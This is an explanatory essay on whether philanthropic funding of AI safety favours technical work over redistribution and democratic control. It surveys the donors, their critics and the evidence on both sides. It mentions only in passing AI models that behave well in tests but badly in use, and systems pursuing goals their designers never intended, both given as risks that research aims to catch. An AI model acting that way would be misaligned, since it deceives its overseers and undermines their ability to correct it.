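# The charge that donor-funded AI safety favors technical fixes over redistribution and democracy

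## Who pays for AI safety, and what the charge says

Non-profit work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, depends on a few very rich donors. Critics charge that these donors have steered the field toward technical research and expert policy advice, leaving too little money for questions about who gains from AI, who loses their livelihood to it, and who makes decisions about it.

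### Terms

AI safety here means research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, especially the loss of human control over AI systems and catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, such as finding ways to detect models that behave well in tests but badly in use. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that control how firms build AI and how people use it. For example, a think tank might draft testing rules for new models.

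Open Philanthropy, the field's largest grantmaker, defined AI governance broadly but funded only a small part of it. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* includes in governance all the norms, laws, politics and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. The grants, though, were for work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", software with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. A study of how scheduling software affects warehouse workers fits the definition, but it would probably have struggled to get a grant unless somebody could tie it to transformative AI.

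Field-building means grants for training, fellowships, events and career support that bring people into a field. The standard example is MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project of some people around a Stanford student initiative. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

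The critics use three main terms. Redistribution moves income or wealth after people have earned it, through taxes, transfers or shared ownership. One example is a tax on AI companies' profits that pays every resident a dividend. Predistribution changes who earns what to begin with, for example through a union contract that gives call-center staff a share of the savings when their employer installs a chatbot. Democratic control of AI means that the public or its representatives have binding power over AI decisions, as when a legislature can refuse a license for a new model. Polling users doesn't give them this power if the company can ignore the result.

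### The donors, and the path of a dollar

Coefficient Giving, by far the biggest funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In late 2025 Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

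Good Ventures, which Moskovitz funds, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Instead, a staff member at Coefficient Giving investigates a candidate, such as BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, and recommends a grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Good Ventures or one of several sister bodies then pays. BlueDot, which received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, itself makes grants of up to $200,000 to people who leave other careers for AI safety or biosecurity. Those people may never have dealt with Coefficient.

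Tuna and Moskovitz hold formal power over Coefficient Giving, their adviser, but by Tuna's own account they have often deferred to it. Coefficient's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of the boards of the two entities that employ most of its staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she relied on colleagues who were closer to AI at a time when her own heart was in global health. Money from donors other than Good Ventures is also growing. Of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025, over $200 million came from these donors.

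Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, uses a quite different method to give money. His Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appoints outside "recommenders", who estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. An algorithm then lets them take turns allotting money according to those estimates. SFF (2023) calls this procedure the S-Process. Twelve people did this for Tallinn in 2025, in a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. These are political restrictions on the industry, so they count against any version of the charge in which donors care only about technical fixes.

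The best overview of the smaller funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many of its figures are guesses from public information. Manifund, a small grant platform, appears on its own list. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises rich people on where to give and looks for clients who give at least $1 million a year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research. AI safety is a small part of its AI funding, which leans toward beneficial uses and faster progress. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that both campaigns on AI and makes grants, took early money from Tuna and Moskovitz, joined Tallinn as a funder of an SFF round in 2023, and published eight grants of its own for 2025.

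Some funds draw on more than one or two large donors. The Astralis Foundation, which works mainly in Europe and Asia, pools money from well over a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

The OpenAI Foundation is furthest from that model. It controls the company that makes ChatGPT and, after the company's restructuring in 2025, held about $130 billion of its equity, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects*. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, promised to spend at least $1 billion over a year on disease research, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programs. AI resilience covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children. By June 2026 the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million of such grants,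 according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*, but on November 1 Manifund still could not find a published list of them.

The OpenAI Foundation complicates the charge more than any other funder, because it is a large donor to work on jobs and inequality, and its wealth rises and falls with the value of a leading AI company. Quartz (2026) reported an initial $250 million for a separate program on workers and the economy, and the foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists sharing economic gains broadly among that program's aims. Another $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations in December 2025, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026).

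### What each kind of organization may do

US law classifies these organizations partly by how much political activity they may undertake. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts. The charity may publish research, train people, make grants and do a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not support or oppose a candidate for office. A private foundation such as Good Ventures is more restricted than an ordinary charity because it may not earmark its grants for lobbying. Many donors also use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor pays in, takes the deduction immediately and recommends grants later, and outsiders often cannot tell which donor recommended a grant.

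A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, such as the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also spend money on elections, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it usually doesn't have to name them publicly. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertisements for or against candidates, but it may not give to their campaigns or coordinate the spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but when a donor is itself a 501(c)(4), the report can name only that organization and not the people who fund it.

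One donor can pay for a think tank's report through a foundation, a lobbying drive through an action fund, and election advertising with personal money, all at the same time. A database of charitable grants will list the grant for the report but may miss the rest, so grant records alone are not enough to establish how a donor tries to influence AI policy.

### From 2015 to 2026

Tuna and Moskovitz began by giving $1 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, when the field was tiny and most people found the risks far-fetched. Two years later they gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them from 2020 alone. Universities and think tanks received more than half of the 37. The list includes the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy roughly guessed that between 35% and 90%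 of that grant supported governance, which suggests that "technical" and "policy" money can't always be clearly separated.

In November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, which had become one of the field's main donors in under a year, collapsed with it, and some grantees had to return money. At the end of that month, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and governments took up the issue of AI risk. Spending on governance grants, which had been a few million dollars a year, grew several times over.

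Budgets are now much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. In its post, Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants organizations to be ready for a wave of new donors.

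That wave would come from the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimates that if donors spent a tenth of their assets each year, they would give about $40 billion annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation gives. The listings have not happened yet, but if these projections are roughly right, much of the field's future money will belong to people who made it by building AI, and the complaint about donors will matter more than it does now.

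### Four claims in one charge

People who make the charge, and people who reject it, tend to treat it as a single proposition. It contains at least four:

1. Most AI safety money goes to technical work.
2. The money for policy goes to experts and not to the public.
3. Labor, inequality and democracy get little.
4. The donors' interests or outlook are the cause.

Grant records can test the claim about technical work once someone decides how to classify field-building, because a fellowship program may train alignment researchers one year and Senate staffers the next. A list of recipients isn't enough to test the claim about experts, since a think tank can hold public hearings and a membership group can hire lobbyists.

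The claim that labor, inequality and democracy get little money depends heavily on whose money is counted. It looks much stronger if the OpenAI Foundation's economic program is excluded as money for something other than safety. Smith put a related complaint to Berger, that this kind of philanthropy was failing to invest in American democracy when that democracy might be falling apart. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on the United States, and would spend more if the cause were as short of money and effort as others. They were discussing democracy in general, though. Giving the public binding power over AI is a narrower cause, and it could be short of money even where voting rights groups are not.

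The claim about causes combines two separate explanations, one of which is self-interest. Anand Giridharadas, a critic of elite philanthropy, argues that the rich back only social changes that leave their own position intact. In this case there are financial ties, since Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In November 2025, Forbes India reported an estimate that the stake was worth $500 million. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025, and Tuna said the aim was to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

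The other explanation is that donors and their advisers may sincerely reason in a way that favors some kinds of work. In an example from an Open Philanthropy document, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers that value to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. A grantmaker who reasons this way will value a goal less if it might backfire. The document applies this to tighter AI regulation, which might push development toward countries with lower safety standards. This reasoning can steer grants away from political campaigns even though it doesn't consider the donor's wealth.

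The fourth claim could be false even if the first three are true. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere were working on the dangers of superintelligent machines a decade before Good Ventures made its first AI grant, so the donors may have funded an agenda that already existed. Perhaps few labor organizations applied for grants, or other foundations may already have been funding work on inequality. *An update from Good Ventures*, from 2024, shows that the donors sometimes decide directly what to fund, since they withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that had made up less than 5% of annual grantmaking. To show that the donors caused the wider pattern, a critic would need evidence that people in the field wanted to do other work and that the donors' money, or the fear of losing it, stopped them.

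## The critics' case: donors back changes that cost them nothing

People suspected rich donors of preferring reforms that require no sacrifice from them long before AI safety existed. Anand Giridharadas, a journalist and former McKinsey consultant, made the case at length in *Winners Take All* (2018), a book about American philanthropy in general. Critics of AI safety funding make a similar argument, though they disagree with him, and with each other, about what motivates the donors.

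### The argument of *Winners Take All*

Giridharadas begins with a group he calls MarketWorld, made up of company founders, "impact" investors, philanthropists and regulars at conferences such as Davos and TED. He defines them as people who want "to change the world while also profiting from the status quo". Louise Russell-Prywata, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, says he means a culture as much as a network. Its members believe business tools can fix social problems, and he compares this belief to a faith whose followers don't always notice how strongly they hold it.

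People with this outlook look for "win-wins", reforms in which nobody loses. *An Insider Takes Aim at Corporate America's 'Elite Charade'* (Lashinsky, 2019) describes a typical case, in which a big company donates thousands of computers to public schools while lobbying against the taxes that would keep those schools funded. The children get computers, but the company has chosen the form of help that leaves its profits intact, and the schools may still be worse off than if it had paid the tax. Giridharadas argues that solving the biggest social problems requires "some people to do worse", and he thinks the privileged have little interest in that.

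Giridharadas sees the same preference in the market for ideas. He thinks "thought leaders", speakers and authors who offer hopeful new proposals that blame nobody in the audience, have pushed aside critics who say who is at fault. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, gives examples in the site's *Is Elite Change Really a "Charade?"*. A MarketWorld audience will welcome a plan to expand a tutoring program, but not a talk on how zoning in places like Connecticut keeps poor black children out of good schools. It will applaud better job prospects for young Latinos, but not a $15 minimum wage. Bruno Giussani, a curator of TED, explained the difference to Giridharadas: donors can address poverty through charity, but talking about inequality raises the question of how they made their money.

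Giridharadas also thinks private problem-solving weakens public problem-solving. He told Lashinsky that giving can "douse public anger" and so prevent public action that would have helped more. His example was Facebook, the source of Moskovitz's fortune. He guessed that without the flattering coverage of Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy, journalists and regulators would have caught the company's misuse of personal data about eight years sooner. He was equally critical of politicians who say government programs no longer work. Barack Obama's White House set up an office of social innovation on that premise, and Giridharadas replied that Obama could vote only because of the Voting Rights Act, a top-down program from Washington. The book ends with a call for stronger public institutions.

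The critics' argument does not require donors to be cynical. Giridharadas says he really thinks the technology founders believe their own stories. Russell-Prywata wanted him to go further and explain how elites can protect their status without coordinating, simply because of their position in the system. This reading makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, since a donor who sincerely considers alignment research the most urgent work in the world will write the same check as one who likes it because it does not threaten his status.

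Callahan agrees with much of this but objects that the book leaves out donors who don't fit its argument. Herb Sandler, a former bank executive, put tens of millions of dollars into progressive groups over 15 years. His foundation paid to create the Center for Responsible Lending, which fights predatory loans, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which funds research on inequality. Sandler money also supported a center at Berkeley whose research underpinned Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Nick Hanauer, an early investor in Amazon, backed the campaign for a $15 minimum wage. The Patriotic Millionaires lobby for higher taxes on themselves. Callahan adds that Donald Trump lost precincts with median incomes above $250,000 by 27 points after promising to repeal Obama's taxes on high earners, although rich voters had plenty of other reasons to vote against him.

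Callahan also concedes, from long experience, that people with structural critiques of inequality struggle to get coffee with major donors, and that most of the liberal billionaires he praises, including Michael Bloomberg and Warren Buffett, avoid challenging the economic system. So Giridharadas has described a tendency, with exceptions such as Sandler and Hanauer. Those two show that a very rich person can fund work that would cost very rich people money. If AI safety donors never do so, their wealth alone can't explain it.

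### Power that nobody voted for

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, raises a different problem in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that makes a bad product loses customers and a politician who backs a bad program may lose office, but a foundation that funds a bad idea answers to neither customers nor voters. McKey (2025) recounts in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming* that when John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, politicians and civic leaders feared that so much private power would undermine democracy. He failed in Washington and got his charter from New York State instead. Today American foundations enjoy tax advantages, can exist forever and have to report very little about what they do.

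In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that large gifts can create a harmful relationship between donor and recipient, in which the donor makes choices that belong to other people. She regards this as a wrong even when the recipients end up better off. Suppose a billionaire offers a poor city $100 million for its schools on condition that it adopt his favorite curriculum. The curriculum may be excellent, but parents who would have voted on it now have to accept it or lose the money.

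Unlike Giridharadas's objection, this one applies whatever the donor's politics. If Moskovitz gave his entire fortune to labor unions and campaigns for a wealth tax, Giridharadas would have little left to complain about, but Reich and Saunders-Hastings would still object that one man was deciding which causes could afford staff. Critics of AI safety funding often conflate the two objections, asking for better grants and then for less donor power.

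Reich himself defends foundations, within limits. He argues that they can pay for things a government answering to the majority may neglect, such as treatments for rare diseases or avant-garde art. Because they face no elections or quarterly reports, they can also fund risky experiments on long-term problems such as climate change. In *Just Giving* he treats these experiments as auditions, in which the foundation tries something out and the public then decides through its government whether to adopt it.

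Early AI safety fits this defense very well. In 2015 few people took the risk seriously, no government had a program for it, and a foundation could risk being wrong. The defense fits less well now that Coefficient Giving expects to spend over $1 billion on the field in a single year. At that scale the donors resemble a research ministry more than patrons of an experiment, so by Reich's argument the public should have much more say over what comes next. McKey worries less about these donors than about "accelerationist" billionaires who regard institutions as obstacles to technology and may never set up a foundation.

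### Ideology and reputation in the AI case

Timnit Gebru applied the complaint to AI safety in a WIRED essay in November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. Gebru, a computer scientist, formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She criticized effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money does the most good and that has influenced most large AI safety donors. She named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who had set priorities for AI research through their funding. She argued that this funding harmed marginalized people while the donors claimed to be working for humanity as a whole.

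She developed the argument in 2024 with the philosopher Émile Torres. Their paper introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as explaining how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, became a dominant goal of the industry. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and argue that AGI's supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while power becomes more centralized. They propose abandoning the pursuit of AGI and building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols.

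Giridharadas thinks that talk of idealism protects a financial interest, whereas Torres thinks that the idealism is real and dangerous. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. In Torres's account, the founders of DeepMind took up AGI because they had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and Google's money came later. If Torres is right, donors would make the same grants even if they gave up every financial interest in AI.

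The TESCREAL argument relies too heavily on the origins of ideas. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements, admits that many people at the AI companies reject the ideology or have never heard of it. Many effective altruists give to malaria prevention. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, itself a critical essay, finds the fear of losing control of machines outside the TESCREAL movements, in a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A donor with strange views about the far future may fund a laboratory that tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, but those views don't determine whether the test is worth running.

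Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, is closer to Giridharadas. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) compares AI philanthropy to a gas company that advertises its partnerships with conservationists. She objects to effective altruists' reasoning as well as the publicity. They model giving on strategic investment, she says, so they take the existing economy for granted and look for the largest measurable return. They therefore favor work within the system over attempts to change it, and their approach lets the very rich see themselves as the greatest altruists in history. In her account, longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, gives AI companies a moral excuse, because the promise of AGI seems to outweigh any harm they do today.

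Crary looks at who funds the institutions that produce these ideas. Tallinn helped found a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk and the Future of Life Institute. Crary reports that the institute received $14 million from Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She argues that such gifts buy intellectual credibility. But she groups companies racing to build AGI with people who want to stop them, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the United States to halt AI research. She also says that people worried about rogue AGI often try to block other kinds of regulation. Her evidence is a quotation that ranks racial justice below a machine takeover as a concern, which doesn't show that anyone tried to block a law.

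Her proposal would also reach beyond AI. She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education. That would exclude the donors she criticizes, but it would also have prevented Sandler's support for inequality research at Berkeley.

### Choosing who works in the field

Donors could steer the field without dictating any conclusions if their money determined who could make a career in it. Shazeda Ahmed began studying this in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums, with four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang). They published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in First Monday in 2024.

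They examined four places where people in AI safety create and pass on ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and methods for deciding what is true. To show how these practices reinforce each other, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and ends up building language models at a technology company. By then the community has shaped most of this person's professional decisions. Members like this one take jobs at companies, universities and policy organizations, which keeps the community's ideas in circulation.

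Ahmed also told Hendrix that FTX's fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching to do research, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant and didn't look into the aims behind it. When Ahmed presented the paper, somebody asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry have to. She answered that it did the opposite, and that she and her colleagues had found people on the forums advising each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she raises a similar worry about newsrooms, where philanthropies fund journalism fellows, some of whom arrive with the field's assumptions. She also says that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety.

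This is good evidence that a recruitment path exists, but weaker evidence that the path is unusual. The paper describes one community in depth and largely leaves out parallel ones, such as AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than economics, or than its own critics. It appeared in a special issue whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed each other's work because they had trouble publishing research about power elsewhere. That is a reasonable response to being shut out, but close-knit groups also behave this way. The one-fifth share of TIME's list needs a baseline too, since nobody has established what the right share would be.

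People closer to the field accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* grants that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn about monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. More transparency would help outsiders catch mistakes in the research, but it would do little for a sociologist of work who can't get a grant.

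### Treating political questions as technical ones

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision systems, focuses on how donors and researchers define the problem. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but find three faults in longtermist reasoning, one of which is determinism. If people assume superintelligence is coming anyway, they ask only how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it and on what terms. The paper cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety by 2023 as a sign of this priority.

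They also object to false precision. Longtermists often multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. Suppose a health program would certainly save 10,000 people, and a research program would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the research saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives on average, fewer than the health program. Add 10 trillion people who might live in the future, and the research saves about 10 million, roughly 1,000 times as many as the health program. Loi and colleagues point out that these probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. The calculation also has no place for the view that human rights are not quantities to trade against larger numbers.

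The critics are right that the result depends on numbers nobody can measure, but the number of future people is only one of them. If the research would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save an expected 800,000 people alive today, without counting future generations. A donor who thinks the danger is large and close can therefore choose the same grants without accepting longtermism, and refuting longtermism would not change that donor's mind.

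The critics' remaining objection is that this funding only appears neutral. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, but people disagree sharply over who should own AI companies or whether employers may use AI to monitor workers. In the critics' view, a funder who looks for goals that nobody opposes will avoid the disputes that democracies exist to settle. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that technologists can use the complexity of AI as cover for making political decisions themselves. *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, treats the concentration of data, computing power and money in a few companies as the central problem with AI, one that requires competition law and binding rules more than better model behavior.

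Loi and colleagues then argue that this framing suits business because a focus on extinction costs companies nothing if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it escapes. This argument leaves out the cost of the remedies. A law that made companies prove a model safe before selling it would hurt profits even if the model turned out to be harmless. Tallinn supports remedies that would cost companies money in this way, including speed limits and off-switches. The argument is much stronger against a donor who funds only research that companies are free to ignore.

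Crary writes that AI safety "excludes AI ethics", the study of harms such as biased algorithms, the exploitation of workers and heavy energy use. On that definition, a count of AI safety grants will include no labor research, even if the same donor funds a lot of it under another name. A fair test must cover everything the donors fund that concerns AI.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

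In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, describes it as part of a wider effort to push existential risk aside in favor of immediate risks. Both sides were arguing about how attention works, with little data at the time.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three survey experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits,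 and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
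|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

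"Significant" here means significant after adjusting for the number of effects tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some effects will look real by chance. The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the only sign of distraction in the table. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the drop disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

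These experiments count against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about ordinary readers, but they could hardly have detected the kind of distraction that critics of donors have in mind. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses at nine out of ten, whereas a dollar spent on alignment research can't also fund a study of layoffs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes, in a University of Zurich press release, claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

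The critics point to institutions where attention is scarce. Hendrix recalled that at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI for the US Senate, Schumer went around the room asking participants to estimate the probability of doom. Ahmed argues that when lawmakers spend their limited time on speculative dangers, they have less for problems with solutions they could already try. Jacob Metcalf, Burrell's co-editor, made a similar point about the fellows whom effective altruist groups pay to work in Congress, asking how much attention they take up. To support the claim that existential risk crowds out immediate risks, Loi and colleagues cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements in August 2025, in which they saw fewer research openings on AI's effects on society. That evidence is thin, and it concerns the companies' hiring rather than donors' funding.

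All of it also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. AI safety money displaced work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have spent it there. Given Tuna's attachment to global health, a larger AI budget may be most likely to take money from malaria prevention, not from the study of automation. The critics have a better case about lawmakers' time, since a committee holding hearings on AI has to choose which AI problem to discuss.

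### What the grants should look like if the critics are right

A loose version of the critique fits any list of grants, because a critic can call funding for research harmless to the industry and funding for regulation a grab for control. The critique becomes testable only when someone says in advance which grants would count against it.

Grants for changes that would make somebody poorer are the best test of Giridharadas's argument. Alignment research and training programs make nobody poorer. Licensing, strict liability and enforced pauses would cost AI companies and their shareholders money. Wealth taxes, public ownership stakes and stronger unions would cost rich people in general, including every donor in the field. If the win-win critique is right, research and training will get a great deal of money, rules on AI companies will get some, mostly from donors who own little AI stock, and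 redistribution and predistribution will get almost none. Large and repeated grants for redistribution would be strong evidence against the critique. So would a donor with a big personal stake in an AI company paying for a law that cut the stake's value. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake is not a clean test, because a loss would now fall on the couple's charitable funds.

If donors shape the field by selecting people, one would expect the same few organizations to train the fellows, employ the grantmakers and receive the grants. One would also expect few grants to go to unions, civil rights groups and social scientists with no earlier connection to effective altruism. Unrestricted multi-year grants to groups that publicly criticize the donors would be evidence against this.

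If AlgorithmWatch's argument about technical framing is right, grants that mention inequality or democracy will mostly fund economic models, forecasts and software for collecting opinions. Very little of the money will reach people who organize workers or bodies whose decisions bind a company. Checking this requires reading the grant descriptions, because a label such as "democracy" could cover either kind of work.

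A single donor's records can't show displacement. That would take figures for all funders over several years, and the critics predict that money for present harms would stagnate or shrink as AI safety budgets grew. A list of recipients can't answer Reich and Saunders-Hastings either, because their objection is about who decides. Answering them would take evidence on whether the public, or even the grantees, can overrule a donor.

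Some of these predictions also fit an innocent explanation. Donors who choose causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem already receives, might skip inequality because large foundations already work on it. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for causes that are short of money and would also cost the donors something, such as drafting a law that gives every citizen a share in the largest AI companies. Donors guided by neglectedness should fund at least some work of that kind if they think it could succeed, but if Giridharadas is right about them, they will find a reason not to.

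## The donors' case: catastrophic risk is neglected and threatens everyone

Tuna and Moskovitz settled on a method for choosing causes years before they gave anything to AI safety. After leaving journalism in 2011, Tuna spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She ignored the advice. She told Forbes India that most donors come from fairly wealthy and healthy circumstances, so if they follow their passions they will miss some of the best chances to help disadvantaged people. The method therefore began as an attempt to correct a bias that critics now attribute to the two donors.

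### The three-part test

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes three criteria for choosing causes. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from donors, businesses and governments. For example, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money. Tractability is whether more money would bring significant progress.

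Lead poisoning does well on all three criteria. It kills over 1.5 million people a year, and philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. There are also known ways to prevent it. After authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient launched a lead fund in 2024 and spent $42 million in the first year.

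Effective altruists sometimes write the test as an equation:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first fraction in the formula measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* concedes that very few people try to solve the formula with real numbers.

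Suppose a donor can give $10 million to a field that already has $100 million or to one that has $10 billion. Assume the two problems are equally important and returns diminish so that each doubling of a field's budget solves another 5% of its problem. The gift would solve 5% × log₂(110/100) = 0.69% of the problem in the small field and 5% × log₂(10,010/10,000) = 0.0072% in the large one. The donor would do about 95 times as much good in the small field, and should choose the large one only if its problem is at least 95 times as important or as easy to solve.

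The result depends heavily on that assumption. If progress rose with the square root of the budget, the small field's advantage would be about 10 to 1, and if every dollar bought the same progress, it would have no advantage. The large field could even have the advantage if progress required a minimum budget. If a campaign for a new law achieves nothing until it has spent $500 million, for example, raising its budget from $100 million to $110 million is a waste. Political work may well have thresholds like this, and a donor who assumes smoothly diminishing returns everywhere will underrate it at some budgets and overrate it at others.

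### Why AI risk passed the test

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the original case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and thought the stakes were high enough, compared with any US policy issue his staff had explored, to make up for the long odds. He worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technology, and that a highly capable system might pursue a goal its designers never intended, though he thought this second danger not very likely overall. Few organizations worked on either danger, and he knew of no other private funder of similar size after Elon Musk shifted his focus to OpenAI.

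Karnofsky also considered automation, which he thought could greatly worsen inequality and many people's job prospects. He gave it lower priority because it would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, its worst outcomes were less extreme, and it was "somewhat less neglected". He added that this judgment could easily change.

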